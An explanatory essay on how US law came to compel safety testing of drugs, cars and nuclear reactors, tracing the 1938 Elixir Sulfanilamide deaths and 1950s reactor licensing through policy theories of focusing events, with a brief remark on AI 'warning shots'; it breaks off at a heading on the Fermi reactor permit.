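# Disasters and compulsory safety testing in drugs, vehicles and nuclear power, and what they imply for AI

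## Three ways the law can compel safety testing

A testing mandate is a legal duty to test a product, or to show test results, as a condition of selling or operating it. United States federal law imposes such duties on drug makers, carmakers and nuclear reactor operators. Firms often test without a mandate because dangerous products are bad for business, but they can skip voluntary tests or keep the results to themselves.

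Popular histories usually say that it took a disaster to turn voluntary safety testing into a legal requirement, and they name one for each industry. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a mandate, because Congress has written several quite different kinds, and partly on what it means for a disaster to cause a law.

### Approval, certification and licence

Under premarket approval, a product may not be sold until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. New drugs are the standard example. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without an approved application, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews. The company runs the studies and submits full reports of them, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA must refuse if the company has not tested the drug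 "by all methods reasonably applicable", if the results fail to show that it is safe, or if well-controlled studies do not support the claim that it works. Too little information to decide is also a ground for refusal, so the burden of proof is on the company. The FDA has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, but the drug stays off the market if the FDA misses that deadline.

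U.S. Congress (1938) had earlier chosen a weaker rule, default clearance, under which a product may go on sale after a fixed period unless the regulator objects. A company's application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, could postpone that date in writing to as late as 180 days after filing, and could refuse the application after offering a hearing. The grounds for refusal already included inadequate tests and insufficient information. So the company had to supply the proof, but its product could go on sale if the government did not act in time.

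It is harder to tell how much this mattered in practice. Smith, who headed the FDA's New Drug Branch, reported in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956) that companies had filed 10,350 applications by the end of that January and that 7,365 had taken effect. Of the roughly 3,000 others, about 1,800 were incomplete, 600 concerned products that did not count as new drugs, and 100 were pending. Companies had withdrawn some 500, usually after objections about safety. The FDA can therefore have formally refused very few. Officials seem to have relied mostly on objections and requests for more data, backed by the power to refuse, so the sixty-day deadline probably let through fewer weak applications than the wording of the statute suggests. But Smith was describing his own office and had little reason to dwell on weak applications that took effect.

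In 1962, the U.S. Congress replaced default clearance of new drugs for sale with required approval, and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Default clearance still applies to the start of human testing. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it sends the FDA its plans and laboratory data, unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold".

Cars, by contrast, are sold under self-certification, in which the maker declares that its product meets published standards and sells it without prior review, and the government checks afterwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, writes the standards. There were more than 60 when NHTSA (2020) explained the system in a notice on its test procedures. Each standard sets a minimum performance in measurable terms, such as how far the chest of a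 belted dummy may compress in a crash at up to 35 miles per hour. The maker may rely on simulation or engineering analysis instead of staging that crash, provided that it takes "reasonable care" and that the car would pass if the agency ran the test.

The same notice extended this logic to cars that the government had no means of testing. In 2016 the agency had told Google that a maker could not certify such a car. Google was asking about a car without a steering wheel, and one of the official tests uses a machine to turn the wheel. In 2020 the agency withdrew that view and held that a maker acting in good faith could certify such a car.

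NHTSA starts checking cars once they are on sale. According to *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's description of its compliance office, staff buy new cars from dealers and send them to contract laboratories. If a car fails a test, the agency investigates, and the maker can examine the car and question the laboratory. A recall follows if necessary. The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010) chapter also provides for notification of defects, so a maker's duties after sale go beyond meeting the published standards.

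A carmaker has to certify only that its car meets existing standards. A drug company must show safety by every reasonable method, so its duty covers even hazards that no official has thought of, at least in principle. Where the agency has written no standard for a hazard in cars, the law does not require a test before sale, and the hazard comes to light, if at all, as a defect in cars already on the road. The advantage for the carmaker is that it knows in advance which standards it must meet and can launch a new model without waiting for a government reviewer.

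Under licensing, a named company needs permission to build or run a particular plant, and it remains subject to conditions and inspection afterwards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes two routes. In the older route, the company first obtains a construction permit and later an operating licence. It submits a safety analysis report covering the design, the site and how the plant would respond to hypothetical accidents. NRC staff and an independent committee of reactor-safety advisers review the report, and the law requires a public hearing before the NRC grants the permit. A newer route, created in 1989, combines the two permissions. The combined licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and the criteria it must meet. The company may not start the reactor until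 the NRC has verified that it has done both.

Much of this testing is calculation, because nobody can melt down a finished power station to test its safety systems. The company still bears the burden of proof. GAIN's *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions*, written by a federal programme that helps reactor developers, explains that the decision depends on whether the applicant has demonstrated that it can meet the regulations. The licence then sets limits, such as the maximum power level. Once the plant is running, the NRC keeps resident inspectors there and judges it by inspection findings and by performance indicators that the operator reports. The operator remains "solely responsible" for finding and fixing safety problems.

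The table sets the regimes side by side. The drug appears twice because the law on drugs moved from one regime to another.

| Regime and example | Who runs the test | Who bears the burden of proof | If the regulator stays silent | Checks after sale or start-up | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval: a drug today | The company | The company, for safety and effectiveness | The drug stays off the market | The FDA can withdraw approval on new evidence | Seizure, injunction, prosecution |
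| Default clearance: a drug under the 1938 law | The company | The company for safety, but the government had to act to block a sale | The company could sell from day 60, or from a later date that the government had set, at most day 180 | The government could suspend clearance on new evidence | Seizure, injunction, prosecution |
| Self-certification: a car | The maker, by any sound method | The maker certifies; the government must show that a car fails | Sales go ahead | Government contractors test cars bought from dealers | Recall, civil fines |
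| Licensing: a reactor | The applicant, with NRC review and verification | The applicant | The company may not build or operate | Inspection and reporting for the life of the plant | Fines, shutdown orders, loss of the licence |

The government doesn't do the main testing before a product reaches the public in any of these regimes. It reviews what the company submits or checks a sample later. The regimes differ most in what happens when the regulator doesn't respond. If Congress cuts staff at the FDA or the NRC, new products take longer to reach the market, while cuts at NHTSA don't delay new cars but mean that fewer of them get checked. Companies therefore have a reason to want a well-staffed reviewer under approval or licensing, and much less reason to want one under self-certification.

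### How an event turns into a law

Political scientists have a vocabulary for discussing the claim that a disaster produced a law. Much of it comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution report (Signé 2026), describes Kingdon's scheme and the work that followed it.

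Kingdon described three streams that run through a political system more or less independently. Problems are conditions that people have come to think the government should fix. Proposals are the solutions that officials, academics and other specialists work out among themselves, sometimes long before anyone in power asks for one. Politics covers elections, pressure from interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon was building on the older "garbage can" model of how organisations decide, which describes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". On that view, a remedy may exist before lawmakers take up the problem, and its backers, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, may have spent years waiting for a suitable one.

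A window can open without a disaster, such as when a statistic worsens or the government changes. An open window doesn't guarantee a law, and an event may lead to a month of hearings but no statute. Some of the later work that Signé reviews distinguishes an "agenda window", in which an issue gets official attention, from a "decision window", in which a proposal has to survive vetoes and win enough votes from the parties.

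Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. It could mean a crisis, a symbol that catches on or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, wanted a definition that he could apply to data, and Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His 1997 definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, reproduce in full, has these elements:

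- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or it reveals the possibility of harm to come.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or "community of interest", such as the users of one product.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, applied the definition of a focusing event to COVID-19 and concluded that the pandemic did not fit, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts and did not stay in one place. By the same reasoning, a steady toll of deaths is not a focusing event, however large it grows. In Kingdon's scheme it is an indicator, which affects the agenda more slowly. A near miss, which shows how serious harm could occur but does not cause harm on that scale, can qualify, because Birkland's wording covers events that only reveal possible harm.

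Writers on AI use a related term, "warning shot", in more than one way. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a page by the research group AI Impacts, quotes a definition under which only a global catastrophe counts as a warning shot. The page uses "warning sign" for an event that raises concern, whether or not it causes great harm. In looser use, a warning shot is a limited incident that could move governments to act before a greater harm occurs. This looser sense is much closer to Birkland's.

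Birkland calls events that meet his definition "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will draw. In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he concedes that the theory is "entirely retrodictive": researchers judge an event's force from what followed it. If a historian of regulation calls an event focusing only because a law came after it, the claim that focusing events lead to laws is true by definition and explains nothing. To explain the law, the historian has to know what was already before Congress when the event happened, and how likely it was to pass.

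This is why a pre-drafted bill, one written before the event that gets it passed, matters so much in both theories. Policy windows close quickly, and regulatory statutes take a long time to draft. Birkland describes how advocates attach an idea that nobody has yet adopted to the event, and argue that the harm would have been smaller or avoided had the idea been law. Opponents play for time, so that alarm fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer. An advocate with a finished text has an obvious advantage in that contest. Birkland argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but do not create policy by themselves. For Kingdon, the finished bill is the proposal stream in its most usable form, and for Birkland it gives advocates a way to turn a sudden burst of attention into law.

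### Mismatch

A bill written before a disaster addresses whatever worried its drafters at the time, which may not be what went wrong. A mandate's mismatch is the gap between what it tests for and what went wrong in the disaster that led to it. Suppose a fuel tank bursts when one car rear-ends another, and Congress responds by requiring brake tests. Those tests may save many lives, but they would not have found the weak tank.

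Birkland's earlier work implied that events teach lawmakers about the real problem behind them, but he now calls that view "at best incomplete". He argues that a large event becomes a symbol, and that each side in a debate can give it whichever meaning suits its goals. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new law after a disaster is not evidence that anyone learned from it, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

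The narrow question for each mandate is therefore whether the new test would have caught the failure if it had been compulsory a year earlier and the company had run it honestly on the product that failed. A test can be of the right kind and still too weak, as when a study looks for the right injury in too few subjects or in the wrong species. A mandate can also be too broad, covering a great deal that had nothing to do with the disaster.

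A mismatch between the event and the law suggests that legislators passed the law because of the event, but that its content came from somewhere else. The law may still be a good one, because the drafters may have been right about a larger danger that had no famous victims. A close match is weaker evidence than it looks that the event shaped the content, since drafters may have had that hazard in mind for years. The dates on the drafts are then a better guide than the text of the statute.

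## 1902 to 1938: the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and the first safety review of new drugs

*History of Federal Regulation* begins its list of major American laws on drugs and medical devices with the Biologics Act of 1902. Congress passed the act after children died from contaminated diphtheria antitoxin. It required makers of vaccines, serums and similar products to hold a federal licence and admit inspectors. In 1906 Congress chose a much weaker rule for ordinary medicines, which was still in force in 1937.

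### What the 1906 Act left to the makers

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited the interstate sale of drugs whose labels misstated their ingredients or purity, as *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* explains. It did not require anyone to test a medicine, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that it did not cover false claims about cures. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned only claims that were "false and fraudulent", and this made convictions hard to get. For example, a jury acquitted the maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics in place of insulin.

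The Act also did not ban harmful drugs. Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft its replacement, wrote soon afterwards in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the FDA could not stop the sale of a drug, "however lethal", if it met its own declared standard of strength and carried an honest label. Congress could not simply extend the food rule, which treated a poisonous ingredient as adulteration, because many useful drugs are poisonous in large doses.

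Harvey Wiley, the government chemist most closely associated with the 1906 Act, had begun to doubt that companies should be free to sell products before testing them. According to an FDA history, he fed volunteers meals with and without chemical preservatives. He expected little effect, but quite a few fell ill at the higher doses. The experiments were poor science, and Congress did not require testing before sale.

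Testing before sale was therefore voluntary. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation, had a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry that examined products and let accepted ones carry its seal. Companies could sell products without the seal, and many did. The pharmacists' association also endorsed medicines, but *Sulfanilamide and the Food Drug and Cosmetic Act*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, calls these endorsements "mostly a formality".

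Sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs against bacterial infection, had undergone considerable testing. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* mentions an extensive study in animals and patients, published in 1937, that endorsed it for streptococcal infections. Medical journals carried warnings about its possible toxicity. According to AIHP, the FDA surveyed the companies making it in the summer of 1937 and drafted a plan to regulate it. All of this concerned sulfanilamide itself, but the danger turned out to be in the liquid that one company used to dissolve it.

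### Four years of bills without a safety review

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, began the effort to replace the 1906 Act. He asked Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, whether critics of the old law were right, and Campbell said they were. With President Roosevelt's consent, Tugwell organised a drafting group of FDA officials, department lawyers and three outside advisers, including Cavers. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor who had once run New York City's health department, introduced their bill on 12 June and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

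The drafters had instructions to keep the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after drugs went on sale. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers far better if it could be made to work. But he was sure Congress would not have passed one, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how to solve the scientific problems of running it. The bill therefore classed a drug as adulterated if it was dangerous when used as the label directed, so that the FDA could seize it once it was on sale. Companies would not have had to show anyone test results before selling a drug.

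To make the case for a new law, the FDA put together an exhibit of products that the existing law allowed. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, lists several, including an eyelash dye that blinded a woman, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and Banbar. A reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors". Ruth Lamb of the FDA used the name for a book, which helped to win over women's organisations. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) describes these groups as critical to saving the bill's consumer protections, and Cavers describes them as the bill's most active public supporters.

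The opposition had more resources. Food and drug companies were spread so widely that every member of the House had some in his district. Drug makers told the public that the bill would take away its right to "self-medication", and publishers worried about losing advertising. Roosevelt approved of the bill but sent Congress only one message about it, in March 1935. Copeland preferred to bargain with opponents, and he kept reintroducing the bill with changes and new numbers. By 1935 the fight had narrowed to three disputes:

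- **Seizures.** The FDA could seize a suspect product in many places at once, which was costly for the maker. Senators from North Carolina and Missouri, where the makers of Vick's remedies and Listerine had their businesses, led a successful effort to restrict this power for mislabelled goods. The Senate vote was 44 to 29.
- **Advertising.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already policed advertising and lobbied hard to keep the FDA out. In June 1936 the House rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died for that Congress.
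- **Review by the courts.** Apple growers used sprays containing lead and arsenic and wanted judges to be able to overturn limits on the residues.

None of this concerned whether a company should test a drug before selling it. The Senate passed the bill again on 9 March 1937. The House did not act on it for the rest of the year, even though it met in special session that autumn.

### The elixir

In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company, a drug maker in Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), written for the FDA's magazine, is the fullest account of what followed. Harold Watkins, the company's chief chemist, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company's laboratory approved the mixture after checking its flavour,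 appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. Massengill made 240 gallons and in early September began sending out what became 633 shipments.

About 72 per cent of the elixir was diethylene glycol, a solvent that damages the kidneys, and about 10 per cent was sulfanilamide. Patients stopped passing urine and suffered severe pain, vomiting and convulsions over one to three weeks, and doctors had no antidote. Many patients were children with sore throats, because a sweet raspberry liquid was easier to give a child than a tablet.

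Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the AMA on 11 October. The AMA obtained samples, asked Massengill for the formula, identified the solvent as the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the problem only on 14 October, from a doctor in New York, and its inspector in Tulsa confirmed that eight children and one adult had died. By then Massengill had sent telegrams asking more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, but had not mentioned any danger. At the FDA's insistence, the company sent new telegrams warning that the elixir "may be dangerous to life".

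The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search, and state and local officials joined them. They went through shipping records and sales slips, 20,000 of them in one establishment, and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen. A salesman in Texas gave up his distribution list only after the state had put him in jail. Some druggists had sold the elixir to strangers without a prescription, and some doctors had kept no addresses. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his five patients had died, but four had. The inspector found one of the bottles on a grave, where the family had placed it according to custom.

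The searchers recovered 234 gallons and a pint. Patients had consumed most of the remaining six gallons or so.

The FDA made 25 seizures, and its only legal ground was the product's name. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, but the product contained none, so the label was false. Ballentine concludes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it, and many more people would probably have died. This may overstate how much the name mattered. Massengill had already asked for its stock back, the AMA had told the public that the elixir was deadly, and state officials had powers of their own. But without the false name, the FDA could not have forced an unwilling druggist to hand over his supply. AIHP notes that mislabelling was also the most serious charge the government could bring against the company.

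Accounts of the death toll differ. Time's *Medicine Fatal Remedy*, published while the search was under way, reported at least 41 deaths. *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), an editorial in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported 71 by 6 November. Cavers wrote of "at least 73, perhaps over 90". The usual modern figure is 105, which appears in Wax's *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* breaks that figure down into 71 adults and 34 children. Other accounts give 107.

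Nobody seems to have explained why published death totals differ between 105 and 107, but doubtful cases could easily account for the two extra deaths. US Deadly Events' *1937 — Sep-Oct, Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol-105-106* lists victims by state, and its state figures add up to between 98 and 106, depending on how many uncertain deaths one includes. Two doctors in Florida disagreed about what had killed a four-year-old boy. An East St. Louis woman had a prescription for the elixir, but her death certificate did not give it as the cause. The FDA decided that the elixir was not responsible for one suspected death in Georgia.

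### How the new-drug clause entered the bill

The bill waiting in the House probably would not have prevented the deaths. Cavers writes that even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions, "it is quite possible that this disaster would have occurred". The FDA would have had a sound reason to seize the elixir, which was plainly dangerous when taken as directed, but it could have done so only after people had begun to die. The bill's rules on ingredients would not have helped much either. The version that the Senate passed in 1937 required labels to list active ingredients and to give the quantities of 19 named drugs. Diethylene glycol, the elixir's solvent, probably would not have counted as an active ingredient and was not among the 19.

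In the special session of late 1937, Copeland introduced S. 3073, which prohibited the interstate sale of any drug "not generally recognized as safe" unless the company held a notice from the Secretary of Agriculture finding that the drug was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a more complete version in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate on 5 May 1938. The House committee added Chapman's text, with small changes, to the main food and drug bill as section 505.

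| | 1906 Act | The bill before the deaths | The 1938 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that is dangerous when used as directed | Legal if the label is honest | Illegal; the FDA may seize it | Illegal; the FDA may seize it |
| Ingredients on the label | A short list of drugs, mostly narcotics | Active ingredients, with quantities for 19 named drugs | The same |
| Directions and warnings | Not required | Required in some form | Required |
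| Safety evidence before sale | None | None | An application for each new drug |

Only the last row changed between the autumn of 1937 and the following summer.

Under section 505, a company with a new drug had to file an application containing full reports of its safety investigations. It also had to list every component, state the composition, describe its manufacturing methods and controls, and supply samples and the proposed label. The government could object if the tests were inadequate, the results failed to show safety, there was too little information, or the manufacturing process could not keep the drug up to standard. If it did nothing for 60 days, the drug was cleared automatically. The Secretary could later suspend clearance if new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe or if the application contained a material false statement. A company could appeal to a federal court, and the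 Secretary could exempt drugs that qualified experts were using in experiments.

Copeland's wording in S. 3073 required a company to get a favourable finding before it could sell a new drug, which amounts to premarket approval. The enacted clause was less strict on this point and let the company sell unless the government objected in time. Cavers records the difference but doesn't explain it. Congress did not require approval of new drugs until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

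The clause covered only safety, so a company did not have to show that its drug worked. A harmless remedy like Banbar could have passed the review, even though a diabetic who relied on it would have died. Other sections of the Act dealt with false claims on labels.

### Whether the test would have caught the elixir

Shortly after the deaths, the AMA's laboratory effectively ran the missing test. It gave rats, rabbits and dogs four preparations: pure diethylene glycol, pure sulfanilamide, Massengill's elixir, and its own copy of the elixir made from pure ingredients. Testing the solvent and the drug separately could show which was poisonous, and the copy could help show whether Massengill's batch had been contaminated. The laboratory concluded that the solvent, at the doses patients had taken, was the cause and that sulfanilamide had played no appreciable part.

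A company that ran an honest animal study in the summer of 1937 would therefore very probably have found the problem. The study would not have needed advanced methods, though it would have had to last more than a day or two because the poison is cumulative. Massengill might not even have needed animals, because several medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol was toxic and could damage the kidneys. Under the new law, a government reviewer could also have caught the mistake. Section 505 required a list of components, so the reviewer would have seen that the solvent made up most of the product and could have asked about it.

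The elixir could still have reached the market under the 1938 law. The company had to recognise that its product was a new drug and file an application. Samuel Massengill, who owned the firm, said afterwards that there had been "no error in the manufacture of the product" and that he could not have foreseen the results. Someone who thinks of a liquid as just another form of a familiar medicine might not apply. In practice, companies seem to have erred by applying unnecessarily, since about 600 of the applications Smith counted by 1956 were for products that did not count as new drugs. A careless reviewer could also have let the 60 days run out, although the company would still have had to do the tests.

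*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 article, makes a more general criticism. It argues that Congress adopted animal testing in haste after the elixir deaths, that nobody had ever validated animals as substitutes for people, and that toxicity often differs between species. This overstates what the statute said about animals, since the grounds for refusal that Cavers lists refer to adequate tests of safety and do not mention them. The argument is stronger for drugs whose effects vary between species, a problem that thalidomide later raised. It has little bearing on the elixir, because the AMA's animal tests correctly identified the poison.

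The new-drug clause therefore closely matched the failure. The Act also covered cosmetics, medical devices, food standards and factory inspections, but those parts came from the concerns of 1933 and had nothing to do with diethylene glycol.

### How much the deaths explain

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) treat the 1938 Act as a case of what they say is a common view among scholars, that regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They use the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg's summary of this "tragedy narrative": a dramatic event shows what an unrestrained market can do, the public protests, and politicians respond with rules. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates. Their study draws on archival records, including Copeland's papers and the files of the FDA, the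 AMA and the congressional committees.

The narrative makes two claims that are easy to confuse: that the deaths changed the law's contents, and that they got it passed. FDA's own history makes both, crediting the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and saying that it "propelled the bill itself through Congress".

There is strong evidence that the deaths changed the contents of the law. Cavers, who had inside knowledge of the earlier drafts, calls the tragedy "directly responsible" for the new-drug clause, and the sequence of bills supports him. From 1933 until the deaths, the main bill went through repeated revisions without gaining a safety review. Copeland proposed one within weeks of the recall, and Congress accepted it with hardly any argument, after years of quarrelling over seizures and apples.

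Cavers's account of how the Act passed is harder to reconcile with the popular story. He writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed", and that the fight was over how strong it would be. He also doesn't describe a public clamouring for the bill, S. 5. By his count, the New York Times put it on the front page once in five years, and that story was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Cavers had worked on the bill and admits he wasn't neutral, so he might have preferred to credit persistence over luck. His count also covers only stories about the bill. The elixir itself got wide coverage, which could have put pressure on congressmen even if they never read about the bill.

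In March 1938, Congress also removed the dispute that had killed the bill in 1936, by giving the FTC control over food and drug advertising in a separate law, the Wheeler-Lea Act. The food and drug bill reached the House floor on 31 May. Cavers does not say that settling the dispute got the bill to the floor, but the dates fit that explanation about as well as they fit the explanation that the outcry did. The FDLI history says that the drug crisis pushed the bill into law, but that it is hard to say how long the law would have taken without public support.

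Opponents kept fighting the bill after the deaths. In March 1938, months after the recall, the FDA's supporters lost the advertising fight for good. Apple growers, who were worried about spray residues, then persuaded a House committee to let any federal district court block a regulation. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, replied that it would be better to keep the 1906 Act than to pass the bill in that form. The House passed it anyway on 1 June. A conference of the two chambers softened the court clause, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June. The growers' success in the House suggests that public anger was not driving the whole bill.

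As Campbell pointed out in 1937, earlier drug deaths had produced no safety review. Dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people for years, and cinchophen, a rheumatism remedy, had caused fatal liver damage. Those injuries came slowly and in scattered places, whereas the elixir killed its victims within about two months, and all the deaths came from one company's product. That made the elixir disaster much more like the focusing events that Birkland describes.

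Campbell also used the case to press for the law his agency already wanted. This fits a pattern in Carpenter's later book *Reputation and Power*, which, according to Reason's review *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, documents FDA officials repeatedly exploiting opportunities to extend their influence. But Campbell's published statement called for a law requiring all medicines to be safe when used as directed, a requirement the bill had contained in some form since 1933. Advance review of new drugs went further, and the drafters had set licensing aside at the start as unworkable. So the Act as a whole was drafted before the deaths, but its most important drug provision appears to have been written in response to them.

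## 1946 to 1961: reactor licensing before any major accident

Congress first required a licence for private nuclear reactors in 1954, before any private reactors existed and before any reactor accident had harmed the public. It made the licence a condition of letting companies into a field that the government had kept to itself. By contrast, companies were already selling medicines when Congress first required safety evidence for new drugs.

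### From monopoly to licence

President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It made the federal government the sole owner of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that made or used it. It also created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency under five commissioners, whose main job was to make bombs. Companies could work in the field only as AEC contractors. Mazuzan and Walker, historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), find it ironic in *Controlling the Atom* (1984) that some of the most conservative members of Congress championed this state monopoly.

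Pressure to end the government's monopoly on nuclear power began to build in 1950. The chemical company Monsanto offered to build reactors at its own expense that would make both electricity and plutonium. David Lilienthal, who had just stepped down as the AEC's first chairman, wrote that no Soviet industry was more completely state-owned than the American nuclear industry. The country did not urgently need the electricity, and *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to the Cold War, because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors. In February 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to let private companies into the industry, subject to "careful regulation".

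The licensing provisions entered the bill with little argument about safety. George Norris, a lawyer for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, copied them almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, the law on radio and telephones. That summer, Congress argued about patents, who should own the fuel and whether a few companies would control the new industry. The committee reports on the bill said it had become "evident" that wider private participation need not endanger the public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August, nevertheless repeatedly refers to the "health and safety of the public", and Congress left the AEC to work out what that phrase required.

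### The two steps

The 1954 Act set up the older of today's two licensing routes, with a construction permit first and an operating licence once the plant was finished. Before granting the operating licence, the AEC had to find that the plant would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", a standard the Act didn't define. For research and development reactors, the Act required the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation consistent with safety and national security. The AEC put all the early power reactors in that class, because none could yet compete with other sources of electricity.

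To get the permit, a company had to show it had the money and technical skill, and file a hazards summary report. The AEC adapted this report from one it had required for its own reactors since 1951. The report described the reactor, its safety devices and the plan for running it, along with the site's population, drainage, weather and earthquake risk. The designer had to list every known hazard, give the calculations and experiments behind each estimate, and say how much radioactive material would escape if something failed.

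Few applicants could supply all of this for a kind of plant nobody had built. The AEC therefore allowed itself to issue a provisional permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site "without undue risk". The company could send the missing information later, and the AEC would judge the final design when the company applied to operate the plant. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that the agency would probably issue provisional permits for all the power demonstration reactors over the next few years.

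Reactor operators also needed licences, a requirement the AEC had opposed. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that each company should be responsible for its own operators. Senator John Bricker replied that "pulling the wrong lever" might matter to the whole community, and Strauss gave way.

The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, a conflict that Congress ended in the 1970s by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby worried that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry just as it was starting. The agency's hazard evaluation staff started with an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries, but had 14 professionals within a year.

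### Safety trials on paper

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was reviewing reactor safety on paper before it began licensing reactors. In 1947 it set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, to examine its own reactors. Some of Teller's friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. Teller later explained that industry had usually learned about safety by trial and error, but that with reactors "the trials had to be on paper" because a mistake could endanger an entire city, whereas a mistake in an aircraft's safety devices might kill 150 people.

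The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to add equipment guaranteeing that it could not happen. Members then tried to think of something worse. If they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. The first engineer on the committee told Teller that safeguards should come from experience, not theory, and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. The nuclear industry came to call the extreme case the "maximum credible accident". Mounfield's *Safety issues siting nuclear power plants* points out that ideas of what this accident was varied with the type of reactor.

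The reviewers feared that a reactor's chain reaction could run away, although the reactor could not explode like an atomic bomb. McCullough, Mills and Teller explained this danger in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper from the mid-1950s. Once the neutrons that fission releases immediately are more than enough to sustain the reaction, power grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every *l*/*k* seconds. Here *l* is the time between one generation of neutrons and the next, and *k* is the fraction by which each generation exceeds the last. In a large reactor *l* might be a thousandth of a second. If *k* is 0.01, power then grows by a factor of *e* every tenth of a second and a thousandfold in about 0.7 seconds. An operator could not react in that time, so the automatic shutdown systems had to work.

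The main danger to people outside the plant was that a runaway would break the reactor open and release fission products, the radioactive fragments left when atoms split. The fuel also keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and this heat could melt the core. McCullough and colleagues compared a reactor to a factory producing explosives and virulent poison "under the same roof". They estimated that a reactor giving off 250,000 kilowatts of heat would produce enough fission products in a year to contaminate, up to the tolerance limit, a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres on each side. No runaway reactor had yet killed anyone, which they attributed to luck.

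Since nobody could stage such an accident at full scale, the reviewers relied on distance and containment. A remote site would protect the public from most failures, including ones the designers had not foreseen. But electricity companies wanted to build near their customers, as McCullough and colleagues acknowledged, and a strong sealed building around the reactor made a closer site easier to justify. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an account of early siting policy, describes how Clifford Beck of the AEC's hazards staff drafted criteria for choosing a site by calculation. The calculation started with the radioactive material in the core and estimated how the weather would disperse it and how it would affect people. The result determined the sizes of an exclusion area, where nobody could live, and a thinly populated zone. One of Beck's basic assumptions was that the containment building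 would hold.

### A permit for the Fermi reactor

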